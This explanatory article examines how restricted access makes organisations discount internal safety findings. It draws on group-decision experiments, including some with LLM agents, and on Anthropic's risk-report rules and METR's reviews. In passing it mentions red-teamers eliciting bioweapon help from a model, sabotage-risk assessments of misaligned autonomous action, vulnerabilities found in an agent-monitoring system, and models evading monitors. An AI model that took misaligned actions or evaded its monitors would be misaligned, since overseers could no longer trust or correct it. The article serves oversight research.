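# Restricted access to internal safety findings, and how organisations discount them

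## What restricting a safety finding means, and how a finding loses weight

Organisations that build or run dangerous technology usually know more about its dangers than outsiders do, because they do the testing and collect the accident reports. Most of them also limit who may read the results, both inside and outside the organisation. These limits protect secrets from thieves and rivals, but they can also mean that a warning never reaches the people who could act on it, or reaches them in a form they have good reason to doubt. AI companies, carmakers, nuclear programmes and intelligence services have all faced this problem.

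In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a new AI model. Its red team, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, discovers that requests worded a certain way get the model to give usable help with growing a dangerous virus. The write-up contains the wording, the number of attempts that worked and the model's answers. Seven people are allowed to read it. When the release committee meets three days later, it has only one paragraph, written by a manager, about remaining concerns in biology.

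The write-up is a safety finding, meaning a result, incident report, assessment or warning that an organisation produces internally and that bears on whether its product or activity is dangerous. The list of seven names is an example of restricted access, a rule or practice that lets only named people or roles read a finding, for security, legal, commercial or reputational reasons. The committee is a decision-maker, meaning a person or body, such as an executive or a board, that can stop, delay or change the activity. Discounting a finding means giving it less weight in a decision than its full content would justify.

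Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from government secrecy. Need to know is the rule that a person may see information only if their duties require it. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out how US officials classify national security information, someone other than the prospective reader formally determines whether that reader needs to know. A compartment is a body of information open only to people individually admitted to it, whatever their rank. The order's nearest equivalent is the "special access program", which has stricter entry rules than normal for information at the same classification level. Redaction is the removal of passages from a document before a wider group reads it. A tear-line summary, of which the release committee's paragraph is a crude example, is a less sensitive version of a restricted report, written so that more people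 can read it. The order directs officials to prepare something similar whenever practicable.

AI developers have added two terms. A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the catastrophic risks its AI models pose. An external reviewer is an outside body that receives non-public material so it can judge a company's safety claims.

### Good and bad reasons for restriction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives four grounds for redacting its risk reports: legal duties such as export controls, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, but each of the four grounds protects against a real harm. Anyone who read the wording that unlocked the virus instructions could use it. A rival could copy a training method carelessly left in an appendix, and an incident report may contain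 a user's private conversations.

Litigation is a harder case. Legal privilege protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and companies need that protection to ask their lawyers frank questions. Anthropic's policy allows the company to withhold a passage from external reviewers where sharing it would endanger the legal right to keep it confidential, though the company expects this to be uncommon and rules out redacting material merely because it is sensitive. Privilege becomes a problem when managers send an ordinary engineering result through the legal department so that no future plaintiff can obtain it. The restriction then shields the company from the consequences of the finding, and may also keep the finding from engineers who need it.

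The Obama order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. The US Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, "Secrecy exists to protect national security, not government officials and agencies." The commission accepted that some secrets save lives, and argued that officials would protect those secrets better if they kept fewer.

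A good reason to withhold a finding from outsiders may be a poor reason to withhold it from the decision-maker. Members of the release committee are unlikely to use the finding to grow a virus or to sell the training method. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a committee adds few readers, and the red team did the work for them. The write-up contains both a recipe and a success rate. Removing the recipe protects the public, and the committee can manage without it. Removing the success rate as well protects hardly anyone and deprives the committee of the figure it most needs.

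### Four ways a finding loses weight

The simplest way for a finding to lose weight is that it never reaches the decision-maker. The commission noted that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers less than fully informed, and the circularity of need to know helps to explain why. A board member can't ask for a finding unless she knows that it exists. To receive it, she has to persuade whoever controls it that a coming decision depends on it, and that person may not know that the decision is coming. AI companies already have some of this compartmentalisation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that being a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. But even the chief executive, the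 natural yardstick for that guess, can lack a finding that a junior engineer wrote, because access to a compartment doesn't depend on rank.

A finding can also arrive as a conclusion without its evidence. People discount advice even when nothing is kept secret. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found across several studies that decision-makers gave others' opinions less weight than their own. They attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not being able to see the adviser's. A summary without evidence makes that difference as large as possible. They also found that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain, which is a problem for a red team whose warnings the committee cannot check. Sharing the evidence would help, but it carries risk. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit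 function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of information an auditor might see: structural (such as safety policies), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as incident records) and technical (such as model evaluations and logs). In their analysis, technical access supports the best assurance but also poses more risk to information security.

Sometimes the decision-maker receives a fair account but may not show it to anyone. She cannot ask her own engineer whether the result is plausible, and a colleague who has noticed something similar does not know to speak up. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested how corroboration affects trust in the person giving a warning. They told 100 people recruited online that the historical rate of UK stock market crashes was 5%, then asked how likely a crash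 was within six months. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated economists' reliability at 0.64 on average. After reading that an economist had predicted a crash, they thought a crash was more likely but trusted that economist less. Their trust recovered when further economists made the same prediction. For a likely event, growth in Norway's salmon population, confirming reports barely changed trust in the biologists who made them. A red-teamer who reports a rare and serious danger is in the first economist's position, and a ban on discussion prevents colleagues from giving the confirmation that could restore trust in the red-teamer. The participants spent about six minutes on imaginary forecasters, so the size of the effect among executives is uncertain.

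The last possibility is that the organisation hides or disguises the source. A reader who does not know where a report came from cannot judge the record of whoever produced it, and if the organisation passes off one kind of source as another, she will judge it by the wrong record. She also cannot tell whether two reports are independent. Madsen and colleagues found that trust fell again once participants learned that the experts had all trained at the same school and used the same models. A reader who cannot check for independence may discount every report to be safe, which gives a finding too little weight, or may count one source twice, which gives it too much. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an intelligence agency that is swayed by several reports of foreign weapons and only later learns that they all rest on one flawed approach.

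### Ignorance, discounting and disagreement

Discounting here means that decision-makers saw a finding in some form, and it moved them less than the full finding should have. If the red-team result never reached the committee in any form, its members were ignorant of it, and their reasoning may have been faultless given what they had. If they read the whole write-up, accept every number in it and release the model anyway, because they expect filters to catch the requests or think the benefits are worth the danger, their decision is informed disagreement. It may be wise or reckless, but wider access would not have changed it. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when a decision-maker suspects that there is more to see and prefers not to ask.

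### How much weight a summary loses

Some arithmetic shows how large the loss can be without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose that before the test a committee member puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 5%. The red team's finding would appear 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 4% of the time if it were not. Now picture 2,000 such models. A hundred are dangerous, and the finding appears in 80 of them. The other 1,900 are safe, and it appears in 76. Of the 156 models with the finding, 80 are dangerous, so a member who reads the full write-up should move from 5% to about 51%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

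(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.51

Next, suppose that she has only the manager's paragraph. She thinks it equally likely that the paragraph reflects the evidence or that the manager would have written it 30% of the time regardless, perhaps from habit or self-protection. For half of the 2,000 models, the paragraphs reflect the tests and warn about 40 dangerous models and 38 safe ones. For the other half, they are written regardless of the tests and warn about 15 dangerous models and 285 safe ones. Of these 378 warnings, 55 concern dangerous models, so her probability that the model is dangerous rises only to about 15%.

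The idea of a source that either tracks the truth or reports at random comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the version set out in *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020), the reliable kind of source never errs, whereas the red team here misses some dangers and raises some false alarms. Merdes and colleagues concede that real sources do not answer at random. Randomness represents the reader's ignorance of how the source works, which is what restricted access produces. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2000) describes a source by two probabilities, the chance that it makes a report if the thing is true and the chance that it makes the same report if the thing is false. For a pure randomiser the two are equal and the report is worthless. They are 80% and 4% for the full write-up, a ratio of 20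 to 1, and 55% and 17% for the paragraph, or about 3 to 1.

Most of the loss comes from that 17% false-alarm rate. Even a small chance that the warning is routine raises the rate well above the red team's own, so a reader who is 90% sure that the paragraph reflects the evidence still puts the probability of danger at only 37%. The warning also reduces the manager's credibility. Only 78 of the 378 warnings reflect the evidence, so the reader's trust in the paragraph falls from 50% to about 21%. Madsen and colleagues observed a change in the same direction. Corroboration reverses the loss. A second warning from an independent source of the same quality would raise the probability of danger to about 36%, and a third would raise it to about 64%, higher than the full write-up achieves alone.

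Silence can be worse than a weak summary. If the committee believes the red team would have reported any problem, and hears nothing because the finding is restricted, its members will treat the silence as a clean result and lower their estimate from 5% to about 1%.

These differences can determine whether a model is released. If releasing a dangerous model would cost the company five times as much as a delay, it should delay whenever the probability of danger exceeds 20%. The member who read the write-up votes to delay and the member who read the paragraph votes to release, and each is right on the evidence she has. The second member's discount is rational, so the fault may lie in the rule that kept the write-up from her, though perhaps not entirely. If the manager never writes routine warnings, the second member was wrong to think there was a 50% chance that this one was routine. If she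 could have demanded the write-up and did not, she is partly responsible. A warning from a source that is at worst random may fail to raise the estimated probability of danger but cannot lower it, so a decision-maker who becomes more confident of safety after reading one must have some reason other than doubt about the source.

### Four questions for a real case

Actual decisions do not come with probabilities attached, but four questions go a long way towards separating ignorance, discounting and informed disagreement.

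1. Who held the finding, and from what date? A warning that existed somewhere in the building is different from one that sat with the decision-maker's own deputy.
2. Who decided? The answer may not be the most senior body. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and any release plans that follow from it. The board normally receives the report afterwards, though it must approve the report itself when the case for going ahead leans heavily on comparisons with rivals' models.
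3. What did the decider see? It could have been the full finding, a summary, a remark in a meeting or nothing. It also matters whether she could check it or talk it over with anyone.
4. What else explains the decision? Money, deadlines and competitors push towards release whoever has read what, and the finding may have been weak.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, and the best evidence usually comes from the people who had access. If the seven readers of the virus write-up also favoured release, the restriction explains little. If they objected but the committee, which had only a paragraph, went ahead, the restriction may explain a good deal, although people who work on safety might have objected more readily anyway.

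## Experiments on information that only some members of a group hold

Psychologists can test in a laboratory how access to information changes a group's decision by dividing the same facts in different ways among similar groups. A company can't make this comparison for a release decision, because it can't rerun the meeting with the red team's write-up available. The usual design is called a hidden profile. The facts that every member holds favour a poor option, while other facts, each held by only one member, favour a better one. Nobody can identify the better option alone, but a group that pools its knowledge can.

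### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked 228 students at Miami University in Ohio to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, such as grades, hobbies and opinions on dormitory rules, which a separate sample had rated. Candidate A had eight strengths, four weaknesses and four neutral items. Candidates B and C each had four strengths, four weaknesses and eight neutral items. A was the best candidate only in having more of the qualities that students valued.

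The students read about the candidates, privately noted a preference, gave back the descriptions and then met in groups of four. In some groups, every member had read everything. In others, each member had read all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths, a different two for each person. These members had also read all four of B's strengths but only one of B's weaknesses. In a third set of groups, members again saw few of A's strengths, but Stasser and Titus gave half of them reason to prefer B and half reason to prefer C, because they thought disagreement might bring out more facts. The members of every group had the complete profiles between them, and the experimenters warned everyone that colleagues' information might differ from their own.

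| What members had read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial descriptions favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial descriptions, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion mostly strengthened whatever people already thought. Where the partial descriptions favoured B, individual support for B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial descriptions chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start. In memory tests after the discussion, students in these groups recalled more of the winner's strengths, which most of them had already known, but no more of the facts that only one member had held. A release committee could fail in the same way even if it includes a red-teamer and its chair reminds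 everyone that others may know more.

### The sampling model

Part of the explanation is a matter of counting. Stasser and Titus put it in words: the more people know a fact, the likelier it is that at least one of them will remember it and bring it up. To put numbers on this, suppose that each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability p. A single holder stays silent with probability 1 − p. If people decide independently, n holders all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the fact comes up with probability

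1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a fact independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up in 30% of meetings and a fact known to six comes up in about 88%. This gap appears even if nobody hides anything or misjudges its importance.

With the same value of p, a group of four students could also go wrong. A fact that all four hold comes up 76% of the time. Candidate A has eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B has four of each. On average the group would hear 2.4 of A's strengths and 3.0 of its weaknesses, but 3.0 of B's strengths and 1.2 of its weaknesses, so B would seem much better in the discussion even though A has the better overall record.

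The formula makes strong assumptions: every holder is equally likely to speak, every fact is equally easy to mention, nobody's decision to speak depends on anyone else's, and a single mention is enough. In practice, p would probably be well above 0.3 for an alarming result about viruses, and may be well below it for an awkward fact that only a junior employee knows. Stasser and Titus dropped one of these assumptions in their fuller account, in which people are more likely to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, so an unwelcome fact is even less likely to come up. Repetition also seems to matter. *Information exchange and use in hidden profiles* cites an experiment by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) in which a switch from a worse to a better choice was more likely when nobody repeated the shared facts.

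Restricting access deliberately lowers n. It probably lowers p too, because a holder who isn't sure which colleagues may hear a finding has a reason to stay silent. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a lone holder raises the finding in one meeting out of ten rather than three. By the same formula, there are two easy ways to make a finding more likely to come up. The first is to add readers. With p at 0.3, a second reader raises the chance from 30% to 51%, while a sixth adds only about five percentage points, so an organisation worried about leaks can get most of the benefit by adding only a few. The second is a duty to report, which pushes p towards 1. This can raise the chance as much as adding many readers would, without giving anyone else the document.

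### Common knowledge and influence

In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge them, first individually and then together. The more members who had a piece of information before the discussion, the more it influenced the group's judgement. This common knowledge effect can arise even when every fact is mentioned in the meeting, because members form opinions before the discussion starts, and a fact that only one of them has read can shape only that member's opinion.

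People who hold restricted information may also have less influence. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* reports that "cognitively central" members, whose knowledge overlaps most with their colleagues', had more influence on group decisions than peripheral members. A specialist who works mostly on restricted findings is almost by definition peripheral, because few colleagues share her knowledge.

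Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave every member the same half of the information and split the rest among them. Groups spent more of their discussion on the shared half, but their decisions improved only when they discussed more of the unshared information.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analysed 65 hidden profile studies, which spanned 25 years and covered 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Decisions also improved with what *Information exchange and use in hidden profiles* calls information coverage, roughly the share of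 unshared facts that a group mentions.

Experimenters design these tasks so that the facts only some members hold reverse the answer suggested by the facts everyone holds. The eightfold figure therefore doesn't measure how often real committees go wrong. In an ordinary meeting, the facts one person holds often point the same way as the facts everyone holds, and missing them does little harm. Safety findings may be an exception, since a company has more reason to restrict a result that threatens its plans than one that supports them.

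### Facts that arrive after people have made up their minds

Full disclosure often fails to solve the problem, contrary to what the sampling model alone would predict. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) let people form a preference from incomplete facts and then disclosed all the facts in the form of a discussion. People tended to keep their first preference, although they now had everything they needed to see that it was wrong, because they gave more credit to facts that agreed with it. This habit is known as preference-consistent evaluation, and later experiments found it in individuals working without a group. The estimate from those experiments is that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason even if members exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly.

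This makes it harder to tell discounting from informed disagreement. If the release committee settles on a launch date in March, receives the full write-up in April and launches anyway, its members had all the information when they launched. But having already decided, they may have given the finding less weight than they would have in February. The restriction would then be partly responsible, even though the company had lifted it, because it delayed the finding until after the decision. If the members would have wanted the launch just as much in February, however, earlier access would have changed nothing. An investigator needs to know when the decision-makers formed their view as well as when they received the finding.

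Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) replicated the experiment with people in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using three tasks. In one, a group chooses where to go in an emergency. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a nearby hill, which makes the hill look like the worst choice. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge on another route, and a second knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two hold the clues that rule out the tunnel. Across the three tasks, 12.5% of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap, whereas in the original 1985 experiment it closed almost none.

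### Groups of AI agents

Language models are convenient for these experiments because an experimenter can run the same meeting hundreds of times and force every member to share all its information. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 hidden profiles, usually in groups of four. When the facts were divided among members, accuracy after discussion averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

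The agents failed almost entirely because they did not share the information they held. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents got 3.7% right in free discussion and 92.6% when the experimenters made each agent reveal everything in its first message. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 17.3% and 98.2%. Milder measures helped less in a separate test on three tasks, where GPT-4.1 agents reached 36.7% accuracy when told that others might hold different information and 46.7% when asked to share all their information, against 73.3% for an agent with all the facts. Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. Part of the headline gap comes from how Li and colleagues built the test. They had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 on which agents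 mostly succeeded with full information and mostly failed without it.

Newer models have the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran 12 models on the same tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest of the 12 with full information, solved 43% of the tasks when they took turns in a fixed order and 95% when each had all the facts. The researchers then added a controller, a program that tracks how far the agents agree and whether recent messages contain anything new. After each message, it picks the next speaker and the kind of contribution to ask for. With a controller that followed simple fixed rules, the DeepSeek agents solved every task, and the average across all 12 models was 83%, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed order. The controller's most important move was to ask an agent that had said little for its most telling facts, which it could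 do without knowing who held the missing fact.

Unlike the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, the agents mostly changed their answer once the facts were disclosed. They had no reputation to protect and had not spent months working on their first choice. Their behaviour is therefore useful for studying the sampling problem, but it is a poor guide to how executives behave after disclosure.

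### When secrecy adds weight

Labelling information "secret" can make people value it more. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on imagined decisions about US foreign policy, and *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a repost of a press report, gives details of two of them. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers. They read one good and one bad thing about each of four foreign politicians and rated whether the United States should support them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.53 when the bad item was labelled "classified" and the good one was public, and 3.01 when the good item was the classified one.

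In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s on a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had once been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public rated it at 6.89. In the third experiment, people thought better of other people's decisions when the decisions rested on secret information. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two nationally representative surveys that when unnamed officials reveal selected secrets about a military action, people infer that the action is succeeding. Secrecy can therefore add weight to reassurances as well as warnings. If a manager tells the board that confidential tests support a launch, the board may trust that claim more than the tests justify.

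These results concern a different stage from the common knowledge effect, which they appear to contradict. Travers and colleagues put the secret document directly in front of the reader, whereas in a hidden profile most members never see the fact. A fact's expected influence on a meeting can be roughly estimated as the chance that it comes up multiplied by the weight members give it if it does. If each holder independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact (p = 0.3), a public fact with six holders and a weight of 1 has an expected influence of 0.88. A secret fact with one holder would need about 2.9 times that weight to have the same influence. In the aircraft experiment, the secrecy label raised the rating of the National Security Council's paper by only about 16%. A rating of quality is not the same as weight in a decision, but the shortfall is large. If the label increased the fact's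 weight by 16%, the lone holder would have to mention it in about 76% of meetings to match the public fact's influence.

The secrecy effect should therefore be stronger than the sampling effect when someone reliably delivers the secret to the decision-maker, as an intelligence briefer does. National Intelligence University (2021) describes a strong preference for classified over open sources in the US intelligence community, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. The sampling effect should be stronger when the secret comes up only if a member happens to mention it in a general discussion.

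Readers probably also have to believe that secrecy is a sign of quality before they trust secret information more. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, summarises the researchers' reasons why people might believe this, including that secret information sometimes is better. In that case, trusting it more is a reasonable guess. But if a company stamps every slide "confidential", the stamp is no sign of quality, and readers may take a legal privilege marking to mean only that a lawyer was copied in.

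The reader must also not notice that anything is missing. Dartmouth (2016) reports an experiment in which people read official documents about the cause of a plane crash. Some saw the plain text, while others saw the same text with passages highlighted in black so that it looked redacted, although every word remained readable. Conspiracy beliefs were more common among those who saw the apparent redactions, and the documents corrected such beliefs less effectively or not at all. The participants were members of the public judging a government, so the result may not apply to a board judging its own staff. Still, a report with visible redactions may earn less trust than a clean summary, even if the summary leaves out more.

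### From students to executives

In experiments with student groups, unlike in corporate histories, researchers can keep the total information identical in every condition, change only how it is distributed, and know which option it favours. When 83% of groups choose A in one condition and 24% in another, the distribution of facts is the likely cause. This is good evidence that dividing information among a group's members can be enough to spoil their decision, even when they are honest and want to get it right.

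The effect may differ in size among executives. The students couldn't consult documents, adjourn or telephone an engineer. Executives usually can, and they know one another. Acquaintance seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were best at identifying a murder suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who knew each other were best when members held unique clues. Other differences make the problem worse in companies. The students were free to speak, didn't risk their careers by raising an inconvenient fact, and hadn't spent a year working on one of the options. The experiments don't show which set of differences matters more, and the answer surely varies from one company to another.

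Several remedies that work in experiments change who speaks or what they have to say. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that telling a group which member was the expert on which subject brought out more of the unshared facts. This remedy suits restricted information well, because a committee can know that one colleague is responsible for biological risks without knowing what she has found. Members then know whom to ask and can notice when she says nothing.

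Structured disclosure made AI agents much more accurate, though it helped less than forcing them to reveal everything at the start. Li and colleagues tried a two-round procedure in which each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Among people, *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) found that an advocacy procedure brought out more facts, both shared and unshared, than free discussion did. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

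Disagreement did not help Stasser and Titus's students, but it did help in a later experiment with 135 groups of three. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right option, and that groups with some initial dissent did better. Among the AI agents, instructing one of four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. An appointed dissenter seems most useful in a group that would otherwise agree too early, and harmful in one that was already pooling its facts well.

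Longer meetings do not always bring out information that only some members hold. Groups tend to discuss shared facts first, so a rushed meeting may end before the others come up, but a longer one can be spent repeating what everyone knows. Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, found better results in smaller groups but not in longer discussions. When Li and colleagues extended the conversation from 15 rounds to 20, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 23% to 13%. Giving every document to every member may overload them, according to *Shared information, cognitive load, and group memory*, and a committee with 400 pages to read may miss the one that matters. People hold firmly to a first preference, so extra time is probably most useful before the meeting, when members who have not yet taken a side can read a short account of the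 finding.

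## Anthropic's risk reports and what outside reviewers could publish

Anthropic has published detailed rules on who reads its main safety findings and in what order. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to producing a risk report every three to six months. Company specialists draft the report and ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read those comments before deciding whether to approve the report. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

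| Readers | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full report and internal comments | Approve the report and the plans that depend on it |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the comments and the executives' decision | Approve or refuse the report if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals; the Trust can also request an external review |
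| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions | Raise concerns |
| All other regular-clearance staff | The report with minimal redactions | Raise concerns |
| External reviewers | Every section, with redactions only for legal reasons | Publish their views, but not confidential details |
| The public | A redacted report that discloses each redaction | Judge the published argument |

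The two people who decide are much better placed than a release committee with only a manager's paragraph, because they have the whole report and their colleagues' objections. The board and the Trust also get the objections, but usually only after the executives have committed themselves. Outside criticism comes later still. Anthropic gives the report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives may have held their view for more than a month, and the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment kept to their first choice after a much shorter time. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

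### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold would be crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be crossed if Anthropic came to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation was plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and that the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration.

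Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company also has to compare its progress with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

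Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed this threshold, largely on evidence that only it holds. If it underestimated its own acceleration, it could conclude in good faith that it had no duty to let outsiders check the estimate. The Trust can avoid this problem by requesting a review, which it can do at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report and urged the trustees to do so next time.

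A report counts as significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully decide whether they agree with Anthropic. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make that judgement. Anthropic expects employees who read the full text to object if it is wrong. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches, including unsubstantiated ones.

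The counting formula from the hidden-profile experiments gives a rough idea of how well 200 readers might work as a check. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a bad redaction, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be only 18%, and Anthropic would need 2,000 readers to reach 86%. Whether 200 readers are enough therefore depends heavily on how willing each one is to object. They also would not decide independently, since they share an employer and may share a financial interest in its success. The policy specifies the number of readers but not their roles, so it does not guarantee that the people best able to spot a misleading redaction are among the 200.

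### How the rules changed between February and July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced risk reports. Until July, the company promised to share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff. It then changed this to a minimum of 200 staff, citing its growth and information that might be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate so widely. Most Anthropic employees may therefore now read a risk assessment that omits information important to its conclusion.

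Other changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. In July, the company committed to disclosing every redaction in a public report, at least in general terms, and said it had already done so in its previous report.

The July version also clarifies that Anthropic can divide an unredacted report among several external reviewers, as long as at least one of them reads each part. This limits what a single leak could reveal and lets specialists concentrate on what they know, but it recreates the conditions of a hidden profile. If one organisation reads about a model's ability to evade monitoring and another reads about a weakness in the monitoring system, neither may realise how serious the combination is.

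### METR's reviews up to May 2026

Anthropic's main external reviewer has been Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though it acknowledges that AI companies have given it free access to models. It can therefore criticise Anthropic without losing a fee, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to see anything confidential.

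The first review was practice for later ones. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's deployed models autonomously taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what the public would not. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the company's report and the review. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and that its public reasons justified them on balance. It also acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

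METR did much the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version from 11 February and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It promised to update its review if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could get approval for one text and publish another. Later that month, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

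METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In May, after reviewing the section on automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

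The February section also omitted evidence without marking the omissions as redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. But the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of models' research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, which the company only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic and did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

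The July rules also have this weakness. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction, and its definition of a significantly redacted report depends on what the redactions omit. Summarising a survey in one sentence may leave out as much as blacking out the results, but it leaves no redaction to disclose or justify. A careful external reviewer can still notice the omission, as METR did, by asking whether a report contains enough information to support its conclusion.

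### The August report

The next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July and included several things that a company concerned only about its reputation would have preferred to leave out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, and admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations over eleven months.

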